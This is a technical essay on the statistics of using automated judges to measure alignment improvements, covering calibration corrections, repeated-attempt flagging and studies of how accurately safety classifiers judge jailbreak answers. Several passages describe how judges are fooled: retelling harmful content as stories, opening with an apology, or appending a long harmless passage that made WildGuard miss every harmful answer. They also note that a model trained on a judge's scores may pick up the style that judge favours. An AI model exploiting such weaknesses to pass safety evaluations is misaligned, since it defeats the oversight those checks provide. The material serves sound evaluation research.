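Constant judge errors shrink the measured difference between two models, so they can let a model pass a non-inferiority test it should fail. Suppose the developer accepts a loss of helpfulness of up to 5 points, and the trained model gives unhelpful answers 6 points more often. A helpfulness judge with a J of 0.8 would measure only 0.8 of that loss, or 4.8 points, and with enough prompts the model would pass. If the judge guessed at random, every model would pass with enough prompts. Developers who use judges to measure both alignment and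 helpfulness should therefore not treat constant errors as harmless when measuring helpfulness.

### Relative reductions and the share of the gap closed

Developers often report a relative reduction instead of a difference in percentage points. In the main example, the true failure rate halves, but the reported rate falls from 26% to 18%, a relative fall of only 31%. The reported fall is smaller because false positives make up 8 of the baseline's 26 points and do not go away when the model improves. If the judge never flagged an acceptable answer and missed the same share of failures on both models, the relative reduction would be exactly right, even if that share was large. The distortion is larger when failures are rare. When the true rate halves from 2% to 1%, the same judge gives 11.6% and 10.8%, a relative fall of 7%.

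A closely related measure is the share of the gap closed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, use it to rate training methods that AI agents devised against ten alignment failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each benchmark they calculate

share closed = (score − baseline score) / (optimum − baseline score),

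with the optimum fixed at 1. Rules score some of their benchmarks, and language-model judges score others.

The rental assistant's judge gives the baseline a score of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. A model with no failures would score 0.90, because the judge would still flag 10% of its answers. That model would have closed (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 62%, of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The false gain from cautious wording would count as closing 23% of it.

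The 62% ceiling also depends on the baseline. If the baseline failed half the time, a perfect model would appear to close 80% of the gap, and if it failed 5% of the time, only 29%. A method that appears to close 60% of the gap on one type of failure and 25% on another may have nearly eliminated both. One way to avoid this is to replace the optimum of 1 with the score the judge gives to answers that people have confirmed to be acceptable. A trained model's score above that optimum would mean that the judge's error rates had changed.

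Chen and colleagues combine the results on each failure's benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. This is a sensible guard against methods that fix one benchmark and neglect the rest, but judge errors can make it fail. Suppose true failures halve on two judged benchmarks, while on a third only the wording changes. The shares closed are then 31%, 31% and 23%, and their geometric mean is 28% when it should be zero. Nothing suggests this happened in their experiments, where they validated each benchmark before using it and also tested the final methods in other ways.

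### Why more test prompts do not help

A larger test set makes the reported rate more precise but no closer to the true rate. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the improvement in two of the cases above, assuming each estimate equals its expected value and the two models' answers are independent samples. The last column gives the chance of certifying the false gain as an improvement of more than 3 points, if certification requires the lower end of the interval to be above 3.

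| Prompts per model | Real improvement of 10 points, reported as 8 | No improvement, reported as 6 | Chance of a wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.4 to 19.4 | −5.6 to 17.6 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 to 11.6 | 2.3 to 9.7 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 6.9 to 9.1 | 4.8 to 7.2 | 99.9% |

Both intervals contain the true value with 100 prompts, because they are so wide, but neither does with 10,000. The developer would then almost certainly certify an improvement that doesn't exist, a risk the rule was supposed to limit to 2.5%. Averaging several of the judge's verdicts on each answer has the same limitation, since it reduces the judge's random variation but leaves its systematic errors.

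Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of test, with 1,000 answers per run and 10,000 runs for each true rate. Intervals based on the raw judge verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a validity problem, which significance tests do not fix.

### When any of several attempts counts

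Safety evaluators often give a model many attempts at the same request and count the case as failed if the judge flags any of them. This makes sense for a harmful request, because one bad answer may be all that a determined user needs. But every attempt is also another chance for a false positive. If the model never fails and the judge wrongly flags each answer with probability f, the chance of at least one flag in N attempts is

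1 − (1 − f)^N.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers (f = 0.01), and a case fails if any of its 100 answers is flagged (N = 100). If the judge's errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will fail about 63% of cases.

False flags also shrink the measured improvement. Suppose that the share of cases with at least one real failure falls from 20% to 10%, and that the judge always flags those cases. The reported rate falls from 71% to 67%, a drop of less than 4 points instead of 10. The effect is small when there are few attempts, because the chance of at least one false flag is at most N times f. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a similar bound for the reverse problem, in which a checker looks for one correct solution among many attempts.

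The 63% figure assumes that the judge's mistakes on different attempts are independent and equally likely for every request. If the judge instead never errs on 90% of requests and wrongly flags 10% of the answers to the rest, the average false-flag rate f is still 1%, but 100 attempts per request would produce a false flag on only about 10% of requests. Evaluators can check which pattern applies by running the full number of attempts on requests where people have confirmed that the model's answers are acceptable.

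Flags that appear only after many attempts are the most likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, shows that the expected share of false positives rises with the number of attempts needed. For a judge that catches every failure and has a false positive rate of f = 0.01, its formula implies that 9% of flags are false on requests where the judge flags one answer in ten, and about 50% where it flags one in fifty. Where it flags one in a hundred, false positives alone would account for all the flags. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains the same pattern in programming tasks by noting that models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where false positives are more likely. Safety training makes real failures rarer, so it increases the number of requests where most flags are mistakes.

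*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors on attacks against four open models. People checked 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently by mistake). The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, meaning the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful.

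That correction suits requests with a single flagged answer. If 22% of flags are correct and the judge's mistakes are independent, a request with ten flagged answers has a 92% chance of containing at least one real failure. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. But a judge may repeat the same mistake on every answer to a request, so it would be more reliable to have a person read the flagged answers until they find a harmful one.

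Both models must also get the same number of attempts, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts at each request and a reported success rate of 89%, while the other had only one attempt and a rate of 31%. But an attack that works 1% of the time on every request would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison can't show which attack is stronger.

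### Graded scores and win rates

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, its average score depends on the share of answers at each true grade and on the average score it gives to answers of that grade. A reported change again combines a change in the answers with a change in the judge's scoring. But the reassuring result about constant errors no longer holds in general.

Suppose people grade the harmfulness of answers as 1 for a refusal, 2 for partial help with an eviction and 3 for full help. The judge mostly overlooks partial help, so its average scores for these grades are 1, 1.2 and 3. The baseline model refuses 60% of the time and helps fully 40% of the time, for a true average of 1.8. The trained model always gives partial help, for a true average of 2. The judge's average falls from 1.8 to 1.2, so the developer reports an improvement although the average answer has become more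 harmful. This happens even though the judge treats both models alike and puts the grades in the right order. The judge is guaranteed to show the correct direction of a difference only if its average score rises by the same amount with each step in the true grade. Developers can check this by plotting the judge's average scores against the human grades.

Fiedler points out that win rates follow the same formula as failure rates. Let w be the share of comparisons in which people prefer the trained model's answer, a the judge's rate of agreement with people in those comparisons, and b its rate of agreement when people prefer the baseline. The reported win rate is then w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − b). With a = b = 0.85, a true win rate of 60% is reported as 57%, which is too low but still favors the trained model. If the judge favors the trained model's style, so that a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the reported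 win rate is 60% even when people prefer the two models equally often.

If a judge adds the same surplus of flags to two models' failure rates, the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. A single win rate doesn't allow this cancellation, so the judge must be equally accurate whichever model deserves to win. Lee and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates of all six models they studied were biased, and in runs with other judges the raw verdicts sometimes ranked models in the wrong order.

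## Correcting judge results with human labels

A known formula relates the reported failure rate to the true rate and the judge's error rates, so evaluators who know the error rates can calculate the true rate. In practice, they estimate the error rates from human labels. If people label only the baseline model's answers, the correction can make a false improvement look larger.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

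Solving the formula for the reported rate, p = f + (s − f)·t, for the true failure rate gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated judges. Subtracting f in the numerator removes the flags that even a flawless model would receive, and dividing by s − f, which is Youden's J, undoes the shrinkage. The rental assistant's judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so the correction recovers both true rates: the baseline's reported 26% becomes (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 20%, and the trained model's 18% becomes (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 10%.

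The estimates of s and f have sampling errors of their own, which carry over into the corrected rate. With failures coded as positive, the variance that Lee and colleagues give is approximately

Var(t) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + t²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of test answers that only the judge has scored, m₀ the number of labelled acceptable answers, and m₁ the number of labelled failures. Suppose the developer has 2,000 test answers from the baseline and 100 labels of each kind. The 95% margin on the corrected 20% is then 6.5 points. Judging an unlimited number of test answers would only reduce it to 6.1, because 81% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

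Labels on acceptable answers are therefore more useful here than labels on failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the judge's error rates on them to decide how to split the remaining labels. For the baseline, the best split is four acceptable answers to each failure, roughly the ratio in a random sample of its answers.

Dividing by J also divides the standard error by J, making it 1.25 times as large when J is 0.8 and five times as large when J is 0.2. The correction can also give impossible results when failures are rare. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the judge with a J of 0.8 would report a failure rate of 11.6%. If that judge happened to flag 12 of the 100 answers labelled acceptable, the corrected failure rate would be slightly below zero.

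### One calibration set or two

A developer that has already labelled the baseline's answers may want to reuse those labels for the trained model. This is shared calibration. It makes the comparison much more precise, because the false-positive rate cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other:

estimated improvement = (p_B − p_T) / J.

Only the uncertainty about J remains from the calibration set. With 2,000 test answers per model and 100 labels of each kind, the variance formula that Fiedler derives for this case gives a 95% margin of 3.4 points on the improvement of 10. If the developer instead labels 100 answers of each kind from each model, the margin is 9.6 points. Separate calibration thus takes twice as many labels and still gives a margin almost three times as wide, since the errors in two independent estimates of the false-positive rate no longer cancel. (These figures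 treat the two models' answers as independent. Using the same prompts for both models and analysing the answers in pairs usually narrows the margins.)

The narrow margin is meaningful only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. In the earlier example, where cautious wording produced a false gain, the reported rate fell from 26% to 20% although the true rate stayed at 20%. With shared calibration, the corrected rate falls from 20% to (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 12.5%. This enlarges the false gain from 6 points to 7.5, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 10.8. Separate calibration uses the judge's lower sensitivity of 0.6 on the trained model and gives the correct rate, (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 20%, but the margin on the difference is 12.6 points.

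Shared calibration divides the whole reported difference by J, including any part that comes from a change in the judge's errors. As long as J is positive, the correction can't reverse a difference that has the wrong sign, and it barely affects whether the difference is statistically significant. Fiedler shows that any method that recovers the difference from the judge's verdicts with shared error rates, not just Rogan-Gladen, has to multiply the reported difference by 1/J.

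### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, works in the opposite direction. It starts from the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample of the model's answers, and uses the judge to correct for the luck of the draw. In its refined version, PPI++, the estimate is

t = t_lab + λ·(p_test − p_lab),

where t_lab is the failure rate in the labelled sample according to people, p_lab is the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and p_test is the share it flags among the other answers.

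Suppose people read 200 of the baseline's answers and find 44 failures, or 22%. The judge flags 28% of those 200 answers but 26% of the other 2,000, which suggests that the labelled sample has a slightly higher failure rate than the rest. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 22 + 0.6 × (26 − 28) = 20.8%.

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human labels. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the failure rate in the human labels, so a low J doesn't inflate the error as it does with Rogan-Gladen. The original PPI always uses λ = 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even with this fixed weight, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. It also proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance possible without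 further assumptions.

These results require the labelled answers to be a random sample of the same model's answers. If the developer used the original PPI with the baseline's labels to correct the trained model's reported 18%, it would subtract the baseline's excess of 6 points and get 12% instead of 10%. This would happen even if the judge's error rates were the same for both models. Fiedler shows that choosing λ to remove this bias reduces PPI++ to Rogan-Gladen.

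A third approach, maximum likelihood, finds the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that makes the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can be implausible, so Shen and colleagues restrict each to a range derived from the labels. If the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, for example, their default setting would keep its estimated sensitivity between about 0.67 and 0.87.

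The default ranges are 75% credible intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the true value and bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in return for lower variance. Their method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that estimates error rates separately for answers on which the judge is more or less confident reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A lower average error is useful for monitoring a failure rate, but it doesn't guarantee that a certificate is wrong no more often than the developer allows.

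### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Lee and colleagues present the reuse of calibration labels as a strength of Rogan-Gladen. They prove that the correction still works when the calibration and test answers have different failure rates, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. In a simulation, they kept the failure rate at 50% for the test answers and varied it from 25% to 75% for the calibration answers. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI and the other corrections they tested did not.

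They consider the assumption realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both sets. But they built constant error rates into the simulation. In their Chatbot Arena test, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of runs, but the calibration labels came from comparisons involving the same model they were evaluating. Neither experiment tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another.

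Fiedler's experiment on MMLU-Pro took its reference labels from the answer key and used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Qwen 2.5 represented an existing model with labelled answers, and Gemma 3 represented a new model without any. Shared calibration used only Qwen's labels, while separate calibration used a full set from each model. PPI++ used labels from both models on half of the calibration questions, so it needed no more labels than shared calibration.

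The table shows Gemma's accuracy lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A plus sign means Gemma failed less often.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
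| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |

In biology, Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, so the raw verdicts put Gemma, the better model, well behind. Shared calibration divided the difference by the judge's J on Qwen's answers, 0.38, which made Qwen's false lead about 2.6 times as large. Separate calibration avoided a confident mistake, but its intervals are too wide to be useful.

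The maths results are milder but perhaps more worrying, because the warning signs were weaker. Shared calibration turned a near-tie into a clear lead for Qwen. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between them before sharing calibration, but here J was moderate for both models, and the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges.

In maths, however, the interval for the difference between Mistral Large's false-positive rates on the two models' answers excluded zero. In engineering, the same judge caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, also a clear difference, while the interval for the difference in J included zero. Evaluators who compared each error rate separately would have had a warning in both subjects.

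PPI++ did well in maths. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, which was 4.8 points on the test questions. With twice as many labels, the estimates were still +14.2 and +13.3, and neither interval contained the true lead. Fiedler attributes this to the poor quality of the judges, but the main cause seems to be the labelled questions, on which Gemma's lead was larger. The published error rates are consistent with a calibration set of 239 questions, of which Gemma answered 193 correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points.

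PPI++ started from an unlucky sample, and the judges were too weak to correct it. Human labels alone would also have been almost 8 points off. Both judges and both label budgets used the same calibration questions, so the misses all come from one unlucky sample and are weak evidence against the method.

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a judge's errors depend on the model. In these experiments, the errors did. If a developer labels some of its trained model's answers and finds error rates similar to the baseline's, reusing the baseline's labels could still distort the correction. With 100 labelled acceptable answers from each model, the estimated difference between the false-positive rates has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a real difference of that size would shift the corrected improvement by about 9 points.

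To limit the possible shift to 1 point, the developer would need almost 9,000 labelled acceptable answers from each model, which is enough to make the judge unnecessary. Fiedler suggests that developers can share calibration in later evaluations once they have shown that the error rates are stable for a given judge and set of models. A newly trained model isn't in that set, so shared calibration is hard to justify for certifying that it has improved.

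### How many human labels a judge can save

If the developer needs human labels for each model's answers anyway, the judge is worth using only if it reduces the number of labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can cut that number by more than half. This holds however many answers the judge scores.

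The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and those labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best method reduces the variance, and so the number of labels needed, by a fraction ρ². For the rental assistant, the judge could therefore save at most 53% of the labels on the baseline's answers and 39% on the trained model's.

Judges save fewer human labels as models become better aligned. When estimating a failure rate, a judge can save more than half the labels only if its accuracy is higher than the share of the model's answers that are acceptable. The rental assistant's judge is 90% accurate, so it could save more than half for the baseline, which gives acceptable answers 80% of the time, but not for the trained model, which does so 90% of the time. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the judge would have to be more than 98% accurate. A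 judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which is good by most standards, would save only 23% of the labels for that model.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. They also show that a high agreement rate doesn't rule out substantial bias. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers, the rate it reports for a model can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Two models judged with 95% agreement could therefore appear in the wrong order even if their true rates differed by almost 10 percentage points.

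With the Rogan-Gladen correction and separate calibration, using a judge can give a worse estimate than not using one. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate has lower variance than an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. For a judge that is right on 90% of failures and 90% of acceptable answers, it does so only when the true failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a failure rate of 2%, the judge would have to be right on about 98% of both. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

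Shared calibration gives a margin of 3.4 points with no labels from the trained model, but its extra precision comes entirely from assuming equal error rates.

### A rule for certifying the improvement

A simple rule is to certify an improvement only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the margin m that the developer fixed in advance:

estimated improvement − 1.96 × standard error > m.

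With a 95% interval, the risk of a wrong certificate is about 2.5% when the true improvement equals m, and lower when the true improvement is smaller. This holds only if the estimate is unbiased and the standard error includes the uncertainty from the labels and from any clustering of the prompts by topic.

The table applies the rule to the rental assistant with a margin of 3 points and 2,000 judged answers per model. "Real" is the fall from 20% to 10%, and "false" is the case where only the wording changed. The intervals assume that each estimate equals its expected value. The estimates from human labels alone and from PPI++ use a random sample of 200 labeled answers from each model. Each Rogan-Gladen calibration set has 100 labels of each kind.

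| Method | Labels in total | Interval, real gain | Chance of certifying it | Interval, false gain | Chance of certifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 0 | 5.4 to 10.6 | 97% | 3.4 to 8.6 | 62% |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | 200 | 6.6 to 13.4 | 98% | 4.2 to 10.8 | 75% |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | 400 | 0.4 to 19.6 | 30% | −12.6 to 12.6 | under 1% |
| Human labels alone | 400 | 3.1 to 16.9 | 51% | −7.8 to 7.8 | under 1% |
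| PPI++ | 400 | 4.8 to 15.2 | 75% | −6.3 to 6.3 | under 1% |

Shared calibration is the best method for detecting the real gain, but it is also the worst at rejecting the false one. Of the three methods that reject the false gain, PPI++ is the most likely to certify the real one. To have an 80% chance of certifying it, the developer would need about 230 human labels per model with PPI++, 400 using the labels alone, and 780 with Rogan-Gladen. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ would still need about 210.

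Feng and colleagues developed a related test for certifying that a single model's failure rate is below a limit. The test starts with the rate the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, then lowers this threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates and in the reported rate. If the limit is 25%, for example, the rental assistant's judge would report a rate of 30% for a model at the limit. With 100 labels of each kind, 2,000 test answers and a 5% risk of a wrong certificate, the allowance lowers the threshold from 30% to 25.7%.

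The trained model passes easily with a reported rate of 18%. The baseline narrowly fails with 26%, although its true rate of 20% is well below the limit. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 28.3% and the baseline would pass. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap", and collecting more labels narrows it.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, the test kept the rate of wrong certificates at about the intended 5%. Tests based on PPI usually certified more of the models that deserved it. The researchers claim in their abstract to control wrong certificates in finite samples, but their theorem bounds the risk by 5% plus terms of unspecified size that shrink as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare or calibration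 sets are very small, and suggest exact binomial intervals for those cases. Developers certifying a well-aligned model will often have this problem, because even a few hundred random answers may include only a handful of failures.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a different guarantee that is easily confused with this one. The judge abstains if it is still too uncertain after searching the web, and the method uses human labels to set the uncertainty threshold. With high confidence, this keeps the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives below a chosen limit. But if up to 5% of verdicts can be wrong on each model, the errors alone could produce a false improvement of up to 10 percentage points. The judge may also abstain more often on one model's answers, and the remaining verdicts would then no longer compare the models on the same prompts.

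Both kinds of guarantee fail if the developer uses the calibration labels to choose the judge. A developer that tries ten judges and keeps the one with the lowest error rates on those labels will probably overestimate how good it is. Feng and colleagues therefore advise choosing the judge on a separate labelled set, or applying a stricter significance level that accounts for the number of judges tried.

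## How judges fare when the answers change

Alignment training changes how a model writes as well as how often it fails. The trained model may apologise more, add warnings or give longer explanations, and if its training rewarded high scores from a judge, it may pick up whatever style that judge favours. A judge may make different mistakes on these answers, so error rates measured on the baseline model's answers may no longer apply.

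How hard an answer is to judge depends on the model that wrote it, the kind of prompt (such as a plain question or a jailbreak, which is designed to get around a model's safety training), and the category of harm. Developers who give both models the same prompts also keep the requested harms the same, so only the model changes.

Training can change the mix of failures, and this alone can change a judge's sensitivity. Suppose the baseline has 100 blatant failures and 100 subtle ones, and the judge catches all the blatant ones and 80 of the subtle ones, so its sensitivity is 90%. If training removes 90 of the blatant failures and none of the subtle ones, the judge will catch 90 of the remaining 110. Its sensitivity falls to 82%, although it still catches the same share of each kind.

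### Near chance on answers to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, examined all three kinds of change and reported the most pessimistic results. It tested four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen 3 32B) on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Each model received the requests directly and with four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR).

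StrongREJECT, an automated judge, screened the answers, and people rated the flagged answers on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves, and a labelling company rated another 4,272. The total matches the 6,642 in the abstract, but the introduction has 6,442. The researchers checked 90 of the company's ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

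The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges, all built for safety work: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For each combination of model and attack, they used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, 2,746 in all, so a coin flip would be right half the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

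The judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Accuracy also depended on the kind of prompt, but no single attack was the hardest to judge for every model.

A different cut-off would not have fixed the judges' poor performance. The researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama's answers, the area ranged from 0.48 with the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 with the GCG attack.

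Accuracy also varied between categories of harm and between individual requests. The researchers raised the average accuracy to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. They chose those requests based on the judges' accuracy on the same data, so 70% is probably optimistic. A benchmark without the hard requests also can't show whether a model has improved on them.

The precision correction that moved Best-of-N from first place to last, in the ranking for Gemma 3 1B, accounts only for false flags. To recover the true rate, the researchers would also have to divide by the judge's sensitivity:

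true rate = reported rate × precision / sensitivity.

If two attacks both have a precision-corrected rate of 20%, but StrongREJECT catches 90% of the harmful answers from one and 60% from the other, their true rates are 22% and 33%. The corrected ranking is therefore reliable only if StrongREJECT misses a similar share of harmful answers for every attack, and the study has no data on that share.

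### What the labelled answers leave out

People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. This was practical because most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But it means StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in the set, and judges often make the same mistakes.

Suppose that the screening judge and the judge under test each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable answers. Suppose also that the tested judge flags 60% of the acceptable answers that the screening judge wrongly flagged. On a random sample balanced between failures and acceptable answers, the tested judge is 90% accurate. On a balanced sample of answers that the screening judge flagged, it is only 65% accurate if it still catches 90% of the failures, because it passes just 40% of the acceptable answers.

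The same judges look much better on answers that no judge had preselected. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that the HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate on 596 human-labeled answers. It caught 97% of the harmful answers, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the others. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured an accuracy of 83% for the HarmBench classifier and 92% for Llama Guard 3 on 100 answers from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests.

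Preselection may not explain the whole gap. Gao used the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate their classifier, and Eiras and colleagues warn that some of their judges may have seen similar data in training. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply but gave instructions that wouldn't work, and a judge with a narrower definition would label such answers differently. A judge's accuracy on a developer's own models probably lies between these extremes.

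The near-chance result is still relevant to attacks, because researchers count flagged answers as successful attacks. But it is a poor guide to how a judge performs on all of a model's answers, and it comes from specialised judges that were already old in 2026.

Labelling only flagged answers also hides the failures that the screening judge missed. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, avoided this when it tested jailbreaks on leading models in July 2026 by having people label 400 answers, including some that its judge had not flagged (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The judge had a false-positive rate of only 2.3% but missed 23.6% of the harmful answers, and its errors varied with the harm domain and the model.

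Defences can also change a judge's accuracy. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares judges with human labels in two settings, with and without defences against attacks. The HarmBench classifier was 82% accurate in one setting and 90% in the other. A judge based on GPT-4 scored 81% and 85%, and ShieldLM, a specialised safety judge, scored 69% and 79%. When a developer adds a defence and measures its effect with one of these judges, the defence may therefore also change the judge's errors.

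### The same content in another style

To isolate the effect of style, Eiras and colleagues kept the content of their 100 answers fixed, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels on at least 99% of answers in every style.

Lists made little difference, and on average the judges did slightly better on them. The judges had the most trouble with stories. The table shows each judge's false-negative rate (the share of harmful answers missed, or one minus sensitivity) and false-positive rate. The last column uses the formula to show the failure rate each judge would report for a model that truly fails 20% of the time.

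| Judge | False negatives, original → story | False positives, original → story | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 35% → 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 18% → 9% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 29% → 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 29% → 34% |

If a model merely started telling stories, a developer would report a large improvement using three of the judges but would see a deterioration using Llama Guard 3. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because each rate is based on 50 answers, and the changes in false positives come from only three or four of them. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise in false negatives is harder to attribute to chance, since it went from missing 6 harmful answers to missing 18.

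A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict its accuracy on altered ones. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, at 93%. But when Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage to the end of each answer, it missed all 50 harmful ones.

Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge may learn to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judges from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Command R and Mistral families, using 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about five kinds of harm. Three people had compared the safety of the two answers in each pair.

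In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology and a refusal but then gave the same content. The correct verdict was a tie, but most judges favoured the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo did so by the largest net margin, 98%. Command R favoured the original by 49%, while the larger Command R Plus nearly always chose a tie.

Developers rarely compare near-identical answers, so the 98% exaggerates the practical risk. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. This moved the win rate by 8 points for the median judge and by 15 for the most sensitive, enough to turn a 45% win rate into 60%. Longer wording moved it by less than 2.5 points, and a friendly closing offer of help moved it by at most 2.

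Even without any change in style, the judges' agreement with people varied by category of harm. Each of the 11 judges agreed with people on fewer than 60% of comparisons about self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on those about child sexual abuse material.

### Whether newer judges have the same weakness

Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Dev and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) with the Judge Reliability Harness, a program that edits answers and checks whether a judge responds as it should. Some edits reverse the correct verdict, while others change only the spacing, wording or length.

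On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict on 68% of exact copies, 72% of paraphrased answers, and 50% to 62% of answers with altered spacing, depending on the alteration. Their errors on exact copies show that many of their mistakes had nothing to do with formatting. On FORTRESS, a set of national-security requests, they did worse on paraphrases (58%) than on altered spacing (73% to 83%). Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting is generally a bigger problem than wording, but they used about ten answers per benchmark, too few to settle which kind of edit causes more errors.

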